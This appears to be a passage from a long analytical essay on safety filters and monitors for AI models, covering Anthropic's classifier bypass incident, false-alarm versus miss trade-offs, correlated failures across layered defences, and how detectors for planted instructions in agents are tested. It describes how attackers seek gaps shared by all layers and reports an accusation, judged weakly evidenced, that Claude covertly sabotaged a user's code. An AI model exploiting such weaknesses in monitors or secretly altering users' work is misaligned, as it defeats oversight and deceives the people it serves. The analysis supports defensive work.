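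Complaints began at once. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but said Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that cybersecurity experts had mixed feelings and warned that the guardrails might not be enough. The filters could be both too strict and too weak, because a filter that raises many false alarms can still miss many harmful requests.

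Early evidence on the filters' resistance to evasion was encouraging but incomplete. Anthropic said that outside participants had spent over 1,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that allows a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

### A bypass in the margin takes the model offline

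Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

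Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed nothing unique to the new model. This is Anthropic's own account, but comparison with other models is the right test, because a miss matters less if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

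The episode shows that the consequences of a miss for an operator can be very different from the harm the miss causes. Anthropic described the harm as negligible, but every user lost the model for 19 days. A government that sees a supposedly blocked behaviour cannot easily tell where the company's safety margin ends, even if the company describes the breach of that margin as minor.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on four questions:

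- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

This is an attempt to agree on the cost rule's C_miss for a particular kind of miss before the next dispute. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first question. A scale that companies draft for themselves may not persuade a government, but a shared scale would at least make the disagreement specific.

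Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and it is much harder to block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

### Narrowing the filters

Anthropic then reduced the number of interventions in several steps.

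| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with new cyber safeguards | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Fable 5.1 |

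For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the filter. Users could now ask about laboratory results and symptoms, and clinicians could get more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists still had little access to the stronger one. The changes seem to have made the filter better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

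The September figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, and part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. The old rules blocked these searches intentionally, so allowing them reduces interventions without making the filter more accurate.

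The change may still have been right. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Defenders also have a strong interest in finding flaws first. But the 60% combines the change of rules with the change of filter, so a reader can't tell from it alone how well the filter works.

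The description of the biology figure also changed. In August, the 85% referred to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures would be nearly the same only if almost all of the fallbacks came from such requests.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1. If the successive cuts multiplied, cyber interventions would be at about 16% of their pre-September level and biology fallbacks at about 9% of their launch level. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the cuts on different products and in different ways.

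### What happened to the misses

We can infer almost nothing about how many harmful requests a filter misses from a fall in the number of requests it blocks. Suppose users send 10,000 biology requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the original filter blocks 9,500, including all 10. After an 85% cut in blocks, the filter blocks 1,425. If these still include all 10 harmful requests, the filter lets through 8,075 more harmless requests with no loss of safety. If they include only five, the filter now misses half the harmful requests, even though the cut in blocks is the same.

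In its August announcement, Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. In September, it said that its own tests and outside ones had found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass of the cyber safeguards. In November, it said the new safeguards were as robust as the old ones, according to Help Net Security. None of these statements gives a miss rate. The September finding is reassuring about the worst attacks, but a filter could pass that test and still miss ordinary harmful requests more often than before.

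Anthropic has published figures for a separate monitor, in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that on Fable 5 it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These numbers measure agreement between two detectors, so a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed doesn't count against the monitor. They also don't measure how often the blocking filters fail.

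The monitor does provide some evidence of misses. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Operators should therefore look for harm in traffic that the filter has passed, because users rarely complain when a harmful request succeeds.

A direct comparison would run the old and new filters on the same collection of harmful requests and report the coverage of each. Overall percentages would give attackers little help, and they would let outsiders judge whether the narrowing had reduced protection. Outsiders also have little evidence for estimating how much harm a miss could cause. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks for that model, although outsiders had reviewed a near-final version for several other risks. It also said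 that the company's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence.

### Choosing what follows an alarm

The cost rule as stated covers only two options, but an operator usually has more. In this invented example, one unit is the loss from refusing a harmless request.

| Response | Cost if the request is harmless | Cost if the request is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer normally | 0 | 10,000 |
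| Let a weaker model answer | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives two thresholds. Handing over to the weaker model is better than answering normally once p exceeds 0.2/9,000.2, or about 1 in 45,000. Refusing is better than handing over once p exceeds 0.8/1,000.8, or about 1 in 1,250. If refusal were the only alternative, the operator would act only once p exceeded 1 in 10,001. A decent weaker model therefore justifies a wider safety margin, because each false alarm does less harm.

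Anthropic likewise argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal. But handing requests to a weaker model works only if that model is weak at the dangerous task. In the launch tests on cyberattacks, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but Anthropic ran those tests in a mode that refused requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8. The results therefore don't show how much that model would have helped an attacker.

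Since the July fix, for example, requests that use the reported technique go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same help. If that help was harmless, as Anthropic says it was, this does little damage, but the block doesn't achieve much either. The best weaker model also differs by subject, and Anthropic now uses Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

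Another option is to degrade the answer, for instance by explaining how a class of software flaw arises without identifying one in the user's code. This is more useful than a refusal but hard to do well, because the system has to separate the harmless part of an answer from the harmful part, and in biology the same laboratory step may be both.

Asking a human works best when decisions are rare and can wait. Suppose a review is half as bad as a wrong refusal and always gives the right verdict. Review is then the best option when p is between 0.005% and 50%. Most doubtful requests fall within that range, so there soon aren't enough experts to review them all. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when an attacker has disguised a dangerous project as ordinary research.

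Review after the fact avoids the wait but can't prevent the first harm. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes the self-assessment monitor as flagging conversations for investigation without blocking them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would flag too many conversations for people to read, which is presumably why it also assigns a priority.

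This kind of review requires the operator to keep records. At launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. Business customers objected to the loss of privacy. Under a later arrangement with Anthropic, business customers store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves.

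Verifying the user changes the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose a certain question is 20 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, and the operator blocks any request with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If 1 in 10,000 requests from the public is harmful, the question has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, so the operator blocks it. If only 1 in 1,000,000 requests from verified researchers is harmful, the chance is 0.002%, so the operator allows it. The operator can then serve both groups without changing how it weighs missing a harmful request against blocking a harmless one.

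Anthropic has set up verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand the cybersecurity programme. The life sciences programme started slowly. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that it had enrolled only its first participants and that biology and chemistry researchers would stay limited to Opus models for the time being. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programmes as recently expanded. Verification takes time, tends to favour people at established organisations, and fails if an attacker takes over a verified account.

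### Limits that users can't see

A user who knows that a filter has intervened can object, rephrase the question or use another model. The system card for Fable 5 also described safeguards related to the development of frontier language models. Interconnects called these the damaging part of the safety story, in contrast to the biology and cybersecurity filters, which notify users when they trigger.

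One security argument for hiding an intervention is that a visible block shows a persistent attacker that the attempt failed. In one of Anthropic's launch tests, an automated attacker restarted or went back whenever a filter blocked it.

When a system mistakenly applies a hidden intervention to anyone else, that person gets no warning. If a researcher asks a model to implement two training methods and gets deliberately weakened help with one of them, the researcher will probably conclude that the method is worse. A refusal would have delayed the work, but the weakened answer produces a false result that other people may build on. Users also can't complain about false alarms they don't notice, so the operator loses a major source of information about them. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter after a launch at which users could see every fallback. A visible refusal that doesn't explain exactly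 what triggered it seems a better compromise, since it withholds the most useful details from attackers without misleading anyone.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it openly described a different kind of limit. According to Help Net Security, the company limited how much the model improved during training at research skills that could accelerate AI development, such as optimising the code that runs on AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. Performance in these areas stayed at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5, and the company said that related abilities such as coding were unaffected. This limit changes the model itself rather than adding a protective layer. It has no false alarms in the usual sense, but it also applies to harmless uses.

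Those uses include biology research. In September, Anthropic presented the ability to write custom code for AI chips as a benefit to biologists. Mythos 5.1 had sped up seven biology models by up to 2.5 times and cut the estimated computing costs of some analyses by 30–60%. Limiting further gains in that skill slows such work as well as AI development, though the people affected can now at least consider the limit when choosing a model.

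Open disclosure hasn't ended the suspicion. In late November, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reported that several developers had accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work, which Anthropic denied. The head of a dating service said that Claude had removed members' skin-tone preferences from the service's matching software and had called the change a bug fix.

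The evidence for sabotage is weak. He had asked a rival model whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. His own timeline describes one of Claude's helper agents labelling ethnicity a "protected trait", which could be an ordinary mistake by poorly supervised software. No independent check of the logs supports the claim of a deliberate company policy. But users can't easily rule out a hidden intervention, so they can mistake ordinary errors for one.

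### When an alarm interrupts a long job

In a chat, a false alarm spoils one answer. An agent that works for hours has many more opportunities to trigger one, and the rest of the job may depend on the interrupted step. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a job with 10 steps has about a 1% chance of at least one. For a job with 500 steps, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

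In practice, alarms tend to cluster, because a job that involves security code may trigger the filter repeatedly while other jobs never do. The average alarm rate across all sessions is therefore a poor guide to how often a long job in a sensitive area will trigger the filter.

The effect is visible in test scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test for agents, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap, though scores also vary by chance from run to run. If the safeguards account for all of it, they interrupted at least 5.1% of the tasks, and more if Opus 4.8 finished some of them.

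How testers score an interrupted task can also distort comparisons. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 got zero for every task in which a safeguard intervened. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Fable 5 still got zero for these tasks, but an Opus model took over when a safeguard interrupted Fable 5.1. Fable 5 scored 17.1% on that test and Fable 5.1 31.4%. Some of the increase may come from the change in scoring or from fewer interruptions rather than from greater capability, but how much is unknown.

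Someone deciding whether to buy access to a model needs its score with the safeguards on, based on what would happen in actual use, while someone assessing what the model could do if misused needs its score with the safeguards off. Reporting both scores, along with the share of tasks interrupted, would make it much easier to see how much the safeguards reduce performance.

Operators can also reduce the damage by having the agent save its work and ask the user how to proceed, or by having the weaker model handle only the flagged step before the stronger one resumes. The second option, like a Simplex controller, needs a rule for returning control, or the job may switch back and forth between the models. If the weaker model finishes the job, the final report should identify which parts it did, because a notice that appeared three hours earlier is easy to miss.

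### When the layer itself breaks

A filter that crashes produces no score. The best remaining estimate of p is then the base rate π, the share of all requests that are harmful. The cost rule says to fail closed if

π > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

and to fail open otherwise. Suppose 10% of a shop's website visitors are bots, and letting in a bot costs twice as much as turning away a customer. The threshold is 33%, so the shop should fail open. For the operator with 100 harmful requests in 1,000,000, failing closed is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 9,999 times as costly as a false alarm. That may be true of help with biological weapons but probably not of insults.

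An outage can change these numbers. If attackers notice it, or can cause it, they will send more harmful requests while it lasts. If the share of harmful requests rises tenfold, the break-even ratio falls from 9,999 to 999. False alarms also do more harm, because people who could work around a single refusal may have no alternative when every request is refused. Failing closed may be justified in a short outage but not in a long one.

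When a filter fails, operators often don't have to choose between allowing all traffic and blocking it all. They can send all traffic to the weaker model until the filter is working again, or limit the full model to verified users. This requires a separate system that still works. Anthropic lacked such a system during its suspension in June, which wasn't a crash. The company had to shut out all users because it couldn't tell which ones the order covered.

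A machine that moves can't always fail closed by stopping, as the car on the level crossing showed, so it needs a backup action that doesn't depend on the failed part.

The software also has to distinguish a missing score from a low or high one. During Cloudflare's outage, some customers' systems received a bot score of zero for every visitor, and their rules treated it as a real result. A separate "no score" value would have let each customer apply a rule chosen in advance. The operator can also set a deadline for the filter and use the same value when it responds too slowly. If the rule is to fail open, the operator needs an alert, because unfiltered traffic looks normal to everyone using the service.

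## Combining several layers

None of the filters, monitors or shields described so far catches everything, so operators usually use several at once. Engineers call this defence in depth. The usual picture of it is the Swiss cheese model, proposed by James Reason, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. The argument behind the picture has three steps:

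1. Every layer misses some hazards.
2. The layers fail independently, so a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another.
3. The chance that all of them miss is therefore the product of their separate miss rates.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates how much the protection gained by combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time, all ten would fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

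Chemical engineers estimate how well several layers work together using layer of protection analysis, a method from the 1990s. They estimate how often a dangerous event starts and multiply by the chance that each layer fails when needed. If a vessel overheats once in 10 years, the operator misses the alarm 1 time in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100, they expect an accident once in 10,000 years. They count a layer only if it is independent of the others and someone can check that it works. If the alarm and the shutdown relied on the same thermometer, the engineers could not multiply by both figures.

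### When a tenth of failures are shared

The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for shared failures. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures come from causes that defeat all similar layers at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two layers misses a share p of hazards, then

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives a combined miss rate of 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. Two independent layers would together miss 1 in 10,000. The table extends the calculation to more layers. It assumes that each layer also stops 1% of harmless cases and that these false alarms are independent.

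| Layers | Joint misses, independent | Joint misses, β = 10% | Harmless cases stopped by at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 2.97% |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.94% |

A third layer hardly reduces misses, because shared causes account for nearly all of the joint misses that remain. It also adds almost one percentage point of false alarms. With only two layers, halving β to 5% would cut joint misses to about 1 in 1,700, so an operator with two similar filters gains more by making them less alike than by adding a third.

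### How many layers must agree

In the table above, one alarm is enough to stop a case. Operators can instead require two layers to agree. Salako and Strigini (2013) distinguish systems that work as long as one of their channels works from voted systems, which need a majority. For layers that each have a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, all errors being independent, the rules give:

| Rule for stopping a case | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | With m = f = 1% | With a tenth of errors shared |
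| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One out of two | m² | 2f − f² | 0.01% and 1.99% | 0.11% and 1.89% |
| Two out of two | 2m − m² | f² | 1.99% and 0.01% | 1.89% and 0.11% |
| Two out of three | 3m² − 2m³ | 3f² − 2f³ | 0.03% and 0.03% | 0.12% and 0.12% |

The last two columns give the miss rate first. When layers share a tenth of their errors, two-out-of-three voting misses slightly more hazards than one-out-of-two voting but raises about a fifteenth as many false alarms.

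One out of two suits cases where stopping is safe and does little harm compared with a miss. Swedish railways used a similar rule in the Gothenburg area, where two separately written programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned the lights red. Two out of two suits an alarm that interrupts an agent's long job or takes up an analyst's morning, if a miss is tolerable. Two out of three suits cases where false alarms and misses both do serious harm, but it requires a third layer, which adds running costs and delay.

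The choice is clearer when hazards are rare. For the earlier operator with 100 harmful requests in 1,000,000, if errors are independent, requiring one out of two layers to flag a request stops about 19,900 harmless requests. Requiring two out of three stops about 300, and requiring two out of two stops about 100. Leaving aside the cost of the third layer, two out of three has the lowest expected cost if a miss is between about 100 and 990,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Two out of two is better below that range, and one out of two is better above it.

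### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The classic evidence on independence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority result. Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random trials, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

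Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and there would have been fewer than 130 such cases if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all those found in the preliminary analysis occurred at both.

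Critics objected that the programmers were students rather than professionals. Knight and Leveson replied that the program written by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications and did not mean that N-version programming never works.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a stronger reason for caution. The missile task contains many "or" conditions, and an error in one condition has no effect when another is true. Inputs that make all the other conditions false therefore expose errors in several programs at once, even if the errors are unrelated. Bishop considers the task something of a worst case. Later experiments did find benefits, but their size varied a lot. In a NASA experiment, the average group of three programs failed only 4 times less often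 than a single program. In a flight-control experiment with better programs, the improvement was about 13-fold.

### Why hard cases defeat several layers

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

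P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product rule. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than the product rule predicts.

Suppose filters developed in similar ways each miss 1% of harmful requests on average. In the first case, all requests are equally hard. In the second case, 2% of requests are so hard that half of the filters miss each one, and every filter catches the rest.

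| Arrangement | Misses if all requests are equally hard | Misses if 2% are hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One filter | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| One out of three | 0.0001% | 0.25% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 1% |

On the hard requests, majority voting is no better than a single filter. If more than half of the filters missed them, voting would be worse than using one. A third filter in this example still halves the misses of the one-out-of-two arrangement, whereas it added almost nothing in the beta-factor model. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could capture how joint failure varies from input to input. The beta factor is useful for a rough calculation, but the same β may not hold for every kind of hazard.

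Layers can also do better than the product rule predicts. Bishop describes a later refinement by Littlewood and Miller, in which different development methods make different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

which is negative if the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. In one experiment on reactor software, Bishop's team found pairs of faults that coincided far less often than chance would predict, as well as pairs that coincided far more often.

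### Language models make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made it cheap enough for people to experiment with it again. Operators can likewise run two or three guard models in sequence at little cost, but the models may fail on the same cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In another set, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing.

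Buying from two companies helps less than it might seem. On the larger set, models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On the smaller set, a shared developer added only about 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. An operator who chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get two that share more of their errors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

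These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong (the joint miss rate). Two models could score 100% and still rarely be wrong together. Filters with only two verdicts would always score 100%, because two filters that both miss a harmful request must give it the same wrong verdict.

The same paper contains a closer parallel to layered defence. The researchers simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. With the models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so errors may not explain the whole gap, but the models' judgements were clearly not independent.

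The researchers also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A guard model from the same family as the guarded system may have a similar weakness.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in methods for training models to behave safely. They rated seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor shared five of the seven:

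- a very high level of capability or a sudden jump in it;
- a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims;
- narrow training that causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
- tasks in which checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it;
- safety training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The ratings are Dung and Mai's judgements, which they call exploratory, and their table and text disagree in places. They also left out monitoring, so an operator can't use the results to see which filters overlap. But an operator can do the same exercise for protective layers in an afternoon, by listing the layers down the side of a table and conditions such as long inputs, rare languages and harm spread over many requests across the top, then looking for columns in which every layer is weak.

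### When someone is looking for the gap

The product rule gives an average over ordinary traffic. As with a single filter, that average doesn't apply to someone who deliberately chooses which requests to send. In the example with 2% hard requests, two filters together miss 0.5% of ordinary harmful traffic, but they miss 25% if every harmful request comes from the hard group. Dung and Mai depict this as an attack that passes through the one hole that all the slices share, however well the layers block everything else.

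Repeated attempts matter even if the layers fail independently. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past two layers, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the layers always treat the same request the same way, the successful request will work every time until someone changes a layer, even though the measured average miss rate has hardly changed.

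An operator facing a persistent adversary should ask how long it would take to find a gap shared by all the layers, and how quickly someone would notice. Limiting repeated attempts and monitoring each account's history may add more protection than another filter that judges each request separately.

### What makes layers fail differently

Separate teams and vendors provide some diversity, but the evidence so far suggests that it is often shallow. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, point out that duplicating a component protects against physical breakdown but not against a design fault repeated in every copy. Nuclear plants therefore often use channels of different design, each of which reads its own plant data and can trigger a shutdown.

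Layers guarding a language model can draw different information from the prompt, the model's activations and a log of its tool calls. Pairing a classifier with Anthropic's probe, for example, worked better than pairing it with a second classifier. A fixed spending limit differs even more from a text filter, because confusing wording doesn't change the sum in a payment order. A layer that reads the guarded model's explanation of its actions adds less, since a mistaken model may give a mistaken explanation. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that using a learned model to evaluate another system is informative only if the two are sufficiently independent.

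The written policy is a shared part that is easy to overlook. In the experiments that Bishop reviewed, the specification was the main source of common faults, because every team filled the gaps in it by guessing. In one experiment, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 original faults and 10 of the 18 that remained after testing. Two filters trained from the same list of prohibited content have the same problem, since both are likely to miss a hazard that isn't on it. Having different people write separate lists would help, though the lists might contradict each other.

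Training data creates similar overlap. If one language model generates the training examples for two filters, both may miss the kinds of input absent from those examples, even if the filters come from different model families. Changing the model family but not the data resembles changing the programming language in Bishop's experiments, where the choice of language bore little relation to the number of shared faults.

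Layers that work on different physical principles can have even fewer failures in common. A robot might combine a learned collision detector with a contact switch in its bumper and a mechanical limit on its speed. The switch acts only after contact and the limit slows all work, but neither depends on recognising an obstacle in an image. Bishop recommends this kind of functional diversity where it is possible, because it can also protect against a mistake in the requirements. Several versions of a program that all follow the same requirements would repeat that mistake.

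Maintenance can gradually make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If an operator retrains two filters on the same failed cases, each will improve, but their remaining misses may overlap more. Reserving some of the cases for each filter alone reduces this risk but leaves each with known gaps for longer. The layers also need separate servers and configuration files where possible, as Cloudflare's outage showed.

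### Estimating overlap from misses

Overlap is easy to measure on cases known to be harmful. The operator runs every layer on every case, even if an earlier layer would have blocked it, and counts the misses. Suppose two filters produce these results on 2,000 harmful requests:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A catches | 1,850 | 50 | 1,900 |
| A misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
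| Total | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |

A misses 5% and B misses 4%, so independence predicts 4 joint misses, but there are 30. Bishop's dependency factor is the ratio of the actual joint rate to the predicted one,

D = P_AB / (P_A × P_B) = 0.015 / (0.05 × 0.04) = 7.5.

If D is 1, the layers fail independently, and if it is below 1, they compensate for each other's weaknesses. Because the estimate rests on 30 joint misses, sampling error alone could put D between about 5 and 11. If we assume the two filters are equally good, the result corresponds to a β of about 0.3.

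The second row of the table is the most useful for deciding what to buy. B catches 96% of harmful requests overall, but only 70 of the 100 that A misses. Suppose a filter C misses 10% of harmful requests overall but catches 90 of A's 100 misses. C is weaker than B on its own, but it is the better filter to add to A unless it has too many false alarms. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the rest. Overlap is better for false alarms, however, if one alarm is enough to stop a request, because two filters that wrongly stop the same harmless requests do less harm than two that stop different ones.

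The counts should be separate for each kind of hazard, because a low D on common content violations could hide a high D on a rarer and more dangerous hazard. Measuring rare joint misses also takes as much work as measuring calibration at very low probabilities, and every test case has to be harmful. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, agree that independence can't be assumed and that the actual dependence is hard to measure, but they see clear evidence that diverse versions bring some improvement.

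Logs from live traffic are a poor substitute, because they don't reveal the harmful requests that every layer passed. A standard trick for estimating such a hidden number, borrowed from counting wildlife, multiplies the two filters' catches and divides by the number that both caught. If the 2,000 requests above had been live traffic, the estimated total would be

1,900 × 1,920 / 1,850 ≈ 1,972.

Together the filters caught 1,970 requests, so the operator would conclude that about 2 got past both, but the true number is 30. The estimate assumes that the filters miss requests independently, so it fails when they tend to miss the same ones, which is what the operator is trying to detect.

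The operator therefore needs a way to find misses that doesn't depend on the layers, such as user reports, investigations of actual harm, or expert review of a random sample of passed traffic. In a cascade, the operator should also send the second stage some traffic that the first stage passed, because the second stage would otherwise never check it. If harmful requests are rare, a random sample will contain very few of them, so the operator also has to insert known harmful cases, though these measure only the kinds of miss that someone thought to include.

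## Testing a layer before it is relied on

An operator who wants to rely on a filter has to test it again, even though vendors publish test scores, because the rates of misses and false alarms depend on the threshold and on the cases that reach the filter. The operator sets the threshold, measures both rates on cases like those expected in use, and then changes one feature of the cases at a time to find where protection drops.

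### Fixing the threshold and the definition of a miss

An operator who tries several thresholds on the test set and reports the best one will overstate how well the layer works. The Qwen team's average had this problem, because it used the better of two modes on each test set. Choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and measuring the errors on another avoids the problem.

Testers also have to count the errors at exactly that threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) re-examined DonkeyRail, a check that compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent has read. If the wording is too similar, the check raises an alarm, because the agent may be passing on an instruction that someone planted in a record. For all 21 published versions of the check, the developers' code had estimated the error rates by interpolating between other thresholds. One version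 had a published false-alarm rate of 50.0%, but a direct count gave 23 in 1,500, or 1.5%.

How a test defines a miss matters just as much. DonkeyRail had an AUROC of 0.998 on its original test set, where the "harmful" label matched the presence of one fixed phrase. Xiao instead based the labels on whether later agents acted on the planted instruction, and the AUROC was 0.76. The two test sets contain different texts, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but only the second figure measures how well the check detects the harm it should prevent.

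Automated labels need checking too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 answers that an automated grader had labeled harmful and found that only 3 contained help someone could act on.

### Testing on realistic traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that use a language model's internal signals to recognise attempts to get past its safety training. They set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on which of four language models it guarded. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but not to 27%. Calibrating on an equally small sample of real prompts gave fewer false alarms, so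 the kind of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts.

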